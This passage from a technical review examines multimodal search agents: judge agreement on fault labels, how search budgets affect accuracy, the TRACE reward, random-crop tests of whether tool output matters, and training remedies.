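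Most of the flagged faults must have been in wrong answers. Phantom grounding became 18.9 percentage points more common in GPT-4o's answers when it had image search, so the judge must have flagged it in at least 33 of the 175 runs, and at most one of those answers was correct. Citing a source that doesn't support the claim may well lead to wrong answers. But the judge was given the reference answer, which could also have made it more likely to find fault with the evidence when an answer was wrong.

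### Do stronger models skip the image?

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rates of phantom grounding and cross-modal contradiction, and the highest rate of modality shortcuts. Wu, Gao and Yang conclude that stronger models still fail silently, but earlier, misusing search results less and bypassing the image more.

Whether this is true depends on the labels, which Wu, Gao and Yang checked by having two more judge models assess the same 100 runs. One came from the same model family as the main judge and the other from a different family. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

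κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge applies the label. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Label | κ, same family | κ, different family | Raw agreement, different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0.916 | 0.817 | 98% |
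| Cross-modal contradiction | 0.513 | 0.467 | 79% |
| Provenance hallucination | 0.322 | 0.322 | 96% |
| Over-retrieval laundering | 0.565 | 0.301 | 66% |
| Phantom grounding | 0.620 | 0.260 | 75% |
| Modality shortcut | 0.260 | 0.031 | 25% |

For the sixth fault, wrong evidence with a right answer, there were too few cases to calculate kappa.

The judges agreed well on whether an answer was correct, but the main judge and the judge from the other family disagreed about modality shortcuts on 75 of 100 runs. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 23%, which is possible only if one judge applied the label to at least 77 of the runs and the other to at most 23. They evidently applied different standards for what counts as using the image. The main judge probably applied the label less often, since it flagged so few correct answers. If so, scoring by the other judge could make the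 gap between 61.3% and 54.0% much wider.

The definition of a modality shortcut is also a problem, because it can include runs where the model recognised the subject by looking at the picture but made no image-related tool call. In the blank-image test from the previous section, only two of 208 correct answers stayed correct without the picture. Both came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 75 answers in the test. It relied on the picture for the other 73, even if it didn't use image search.

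The test covers only correct answers, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have ignored the picture in some runs that ended in a wrong answer. In some runs it misidentified the picture and answered without an image search. Those are real failures, and anyone could check the tool logs for a missing image search without having to judge what "using the image" means. But the broader claim about stronger models is based on one model and on a label that judges barely agree on.

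### When more searching lowers accuracy

An agent that doubts its results can search again, but more searching doesn't always help. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B budgets of two, four, six and eight tool calls. On FVQA, accuracy was highest with two calls (66.6%), fell to 65.4% with four and kept falling as the budget grew. On BrowseComp-VL, it peaked at 36.1% with four calls. The benchmarks probably differ because an image search and a text search are enough for many FVQA questions, while BrowseComp-VL questions take more steps.

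The exact peaks are less certain. In Li and colleagues' main evaluation, the same model scored 70.2% on FVQA and 37.9% on BrowseComp-VL, higher than with any call budget in this test. Differences in the set-up evidently changed the scores by more than the 1.2 points that separated two calls from four.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to misleading material that builds up as the agent searches. They tested sensitivity to such material on 48 questions that Qwen3-VL-235B had answered correctly from a clean record of searches. Accuracy was 89.0% after they inserted one misleading snippet and 88.3% after they inserted ten. Nearly all of the drop came with the first snippet, so accumulation doesn't explain much. Some of the initial drop may not be due to the snippet, because the experiment also shuffled the order of the evidence and used only questions that the model had already answered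 correctly.

In the study of six text-only agents, those that answered a question correctly made on average 14 fewer search calls than those that got it wrong. The extra calls may not have caused the errors, because an agent that can't find the evidence keeps looking.

HyperEyes responds with a training reward called TRACE, which compares each attempt with a reference for that question. The reference starts as the number of search rounds and the total number of tool calls in an earlier successful attempt. Whenever a later success takes fewer rounds, that attempt becomes the new reference. Suppose the reference for the Spitfire question is two rounds with one call each:

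| Attempt | Adjustment for tool use | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, two rounds and two calls | +0.05 to +0.20 | 1.05 to 1.20 |
| Right, no search | 0 | 1.00 |
| Right, four rounds | −0.10 to −0.02 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Wrong, two or three rounds | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, fewer than two rounds or more than three | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Within each range, attempts with fewer rounds than others in their group get more. A badly formatted attempt loses a further 0.5.

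Li and colleagues reward a right answer found through an efficient search more than a right answer from memory, because they want to discourage guessing. MMSearch-R1 does the opposite by penalising searches. Li and colleagues also removed the training questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without tools. Their reward should therefore teach an agent to search briefly, but not to recognise when it doesn't need to search.

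They trained Qwen3-VL-30B with several rewards and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Search rounds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58.8% | 2.9 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 58.3% | 6.9 |
| GRPO, TRACE with a fixed reference | 61.1% | 2.5 |
| GRPO, TRACE with a tightening reference | 62.7% | 2.2 |

Rewarding correctness alone more than doubled the number of rounds without improving average accuracy. It raised accuracy by about five points on BrowseComp-VL and MMSearch-Plus but lowered it by 1 to 5 points on the other four benchmarks. TRACE scored 3.9 points higher than imitation, with fewer rounds.

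Dai and colleagues tried a similar idea with less success, giving SimpleSearch-VL a bonus for reaching a correct answer in fewer rounds than before. Its searches became shorter, but accuracy didn't consistently improve, so they left the bonus out of the final system.

### Whether tool output changes the answer

A correct answer after a tool call doesn't prove that the call helped. Two 2026 studies tested directly whether tool calls helped, but neither tested search. Their agents cropped and enlarged the picture or, in some cases, wrote code to edit it or do calculations.

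*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (June 2026) examines two open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, on tasks such as reading text, interpreting charts and solving mathematics problems. The researchers compared each agent with the same model told not to use tools, and with a separate model trained without tools. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two comparison models. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These figures slightly overstate how little the tools helped, because two models have two chances to get each problem right.

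A cleaner comparison tests the same model with and without tools, and there the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools turned 9.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

The researchers also edited finished runs to see which part of a tool call mattered. When they kept DeepEyesV2's request but replaced the tool's output with an empty placeholder, whether its answer was right didn't change on 83% to 94% of problems, depending on the task. The answer was less stable when they kept the output and deleted the request. DeepEyesV2 seems to depend more on making the tool call than on the output. The phrase "learned reflex" in the previous section refers to this behaviour, which involves image processing and code, so it isn't direct evidence of needless searching.

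Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied agents that crop and zoom. In August 2026 they compared direct answers with tool use, then replaced every crop an agent requested with a random crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. These are the accuracies of five of their six models on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details:

| Model | No tools | Real crops | Random crops |
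|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes performed just as well with random crops as with the crops it requested. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B clearly respond to what the tool returns. They often detected that a crop was wrong and requested another, and many of their runs hit the call limit without an answer. Forcing an answer at the limit recovered only part of the lost performance.

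Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of a single crop. Let g be the probability the model gives the correct option minus the probability it gives the strongest wrong one. The Visual Evidence Gain of a crop is

VEG = g(after the real crop) − g(after a random crop)

If g is 0.8 after the real crop and 0.3 after a random one, the gain from the crop's content is 0.5. This measure changes only the returned picture and keeps the agent's request and earlier steps, while TAR's similar Tool Credit Score removes the whole trace. The gain was practically zero (within 0.01 in either direction) for 81% of DeepEyes's crops, 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 29% of Mini-o3's.

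Wang and colleagues also sorted runs into four groups: no tool call, calls whose output had no useful effect, useful calls with poor planning (such as continuing after the answer was clear), and well-judged calls. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the well-judged group made up 20.9% of runs and contributed 7.6 points of accuracy, more than the overall net gain of 6.9. The researchers call the impression that tools help broadly an "illusion". But unlike the random-crop experiment, this grouping makes some of the concentration inevitable. A run counts as well judged only if the model wasn't already confident of the right answer and a crop moved it towards that answer, so most of the gains would fall in this group whatever the agent did.

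### How far this applies to search

A search can supply a fact the model never learned, whereas a crop only shows part of a picture the model already has, so the model can often manage without the crop. The text-only agents that missed the key evidence answered only 2.2% of questions correctly, so search results must have changed many of the other agents' answers. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, search tools raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy on FVQA from 44.2% to 70.2%, which would be hard to explain if the model ignored what it retrieved. Wang and colleagues themselves say that external search may behave differently from cropping.

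Agents are more likely to use search results on questions that the model can already answer. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), where agents could search the web during long engineering tasks, retrieved content changed the final product in 110 of 363 runs. Of the 180 retrieved ideas that ended up in a product, 132 also appeared in runs by the same model without web access. Helpful searches included ones for precise missing details, such as the syntax of an instruction.

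Most of the agents in the two studies of image tools are small, open models, and stronger models may use tool output better than Thyme or DeepEyes does. In *VTC-Bench*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 32 image-processing tools. Open models gained little or nothing, while most commercial ones improved. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score, for example, rose from 44.4% to 51.2%.

The random-crop method would also work for search. A researcher could secretly replace the image results for the Spitfire photograph with results for a different aircraft. An agent that ignores its results would give the same answer as before, one that trusts them without checking would name the wrong designer, and one that checks them would reject them and search again.

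### Remedies that researchers have tested

Dai and colleagues trained SimpleSearch-VL to check search results against the image. They collected searches by Qwen3-VL-235B and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite the reasoning to compare each returned thumbnail with the searched part of the image before relying on its title or link. The tool calls and results stayed the same. A model trained to imitate the rewritten examples averaged 64.4% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 61.0% for one trained on the originals. After reinforcement learning, the two models averaged 69.8% and 64.9%.

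The checking probably helped, since removing the thumbnails lowered both trained versions' scores. But most of the first gain came from BrowseComp-VL, where accuracy rose by 12 points on a sample of 100 questions, while accuracy on FVQA fell by two points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also filtered out examples with weak evidence, so better examples may also have contributed to the improvement.

Another remedy is for the search agent to summarise each web page itself, with the question in mind, instead of passing it to a separate model. SimpleSearch-VL does this. Its average accuracy was 69.8% with its own summaries, 67.9% with summaries by Qwen3-VL-8B and 67.2% with summaries by the larger Qwen3-VL-30B. SimpleSearch-VL was trained on its own summaries, so familiarity may explain part of the advantage.

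GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole attempt, so in cases like Dan Reeder's, training discourages the good searches along with the bad comparison of the track lists. To address this, Li and colleagues added a term, for wrong attempts only, that pulls each token's probability towards that of a stronger teacher model. This term can reinforce the sound steps and correct the faulty ones. With HyperEyes-235B as the teacher, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 62.7% to 64.0%, and three training runs with different random seeds differed by at most 0.4 points. With the ordinary Qwen3-VL-235B as the teacher, accuracy fell to 46.3%.
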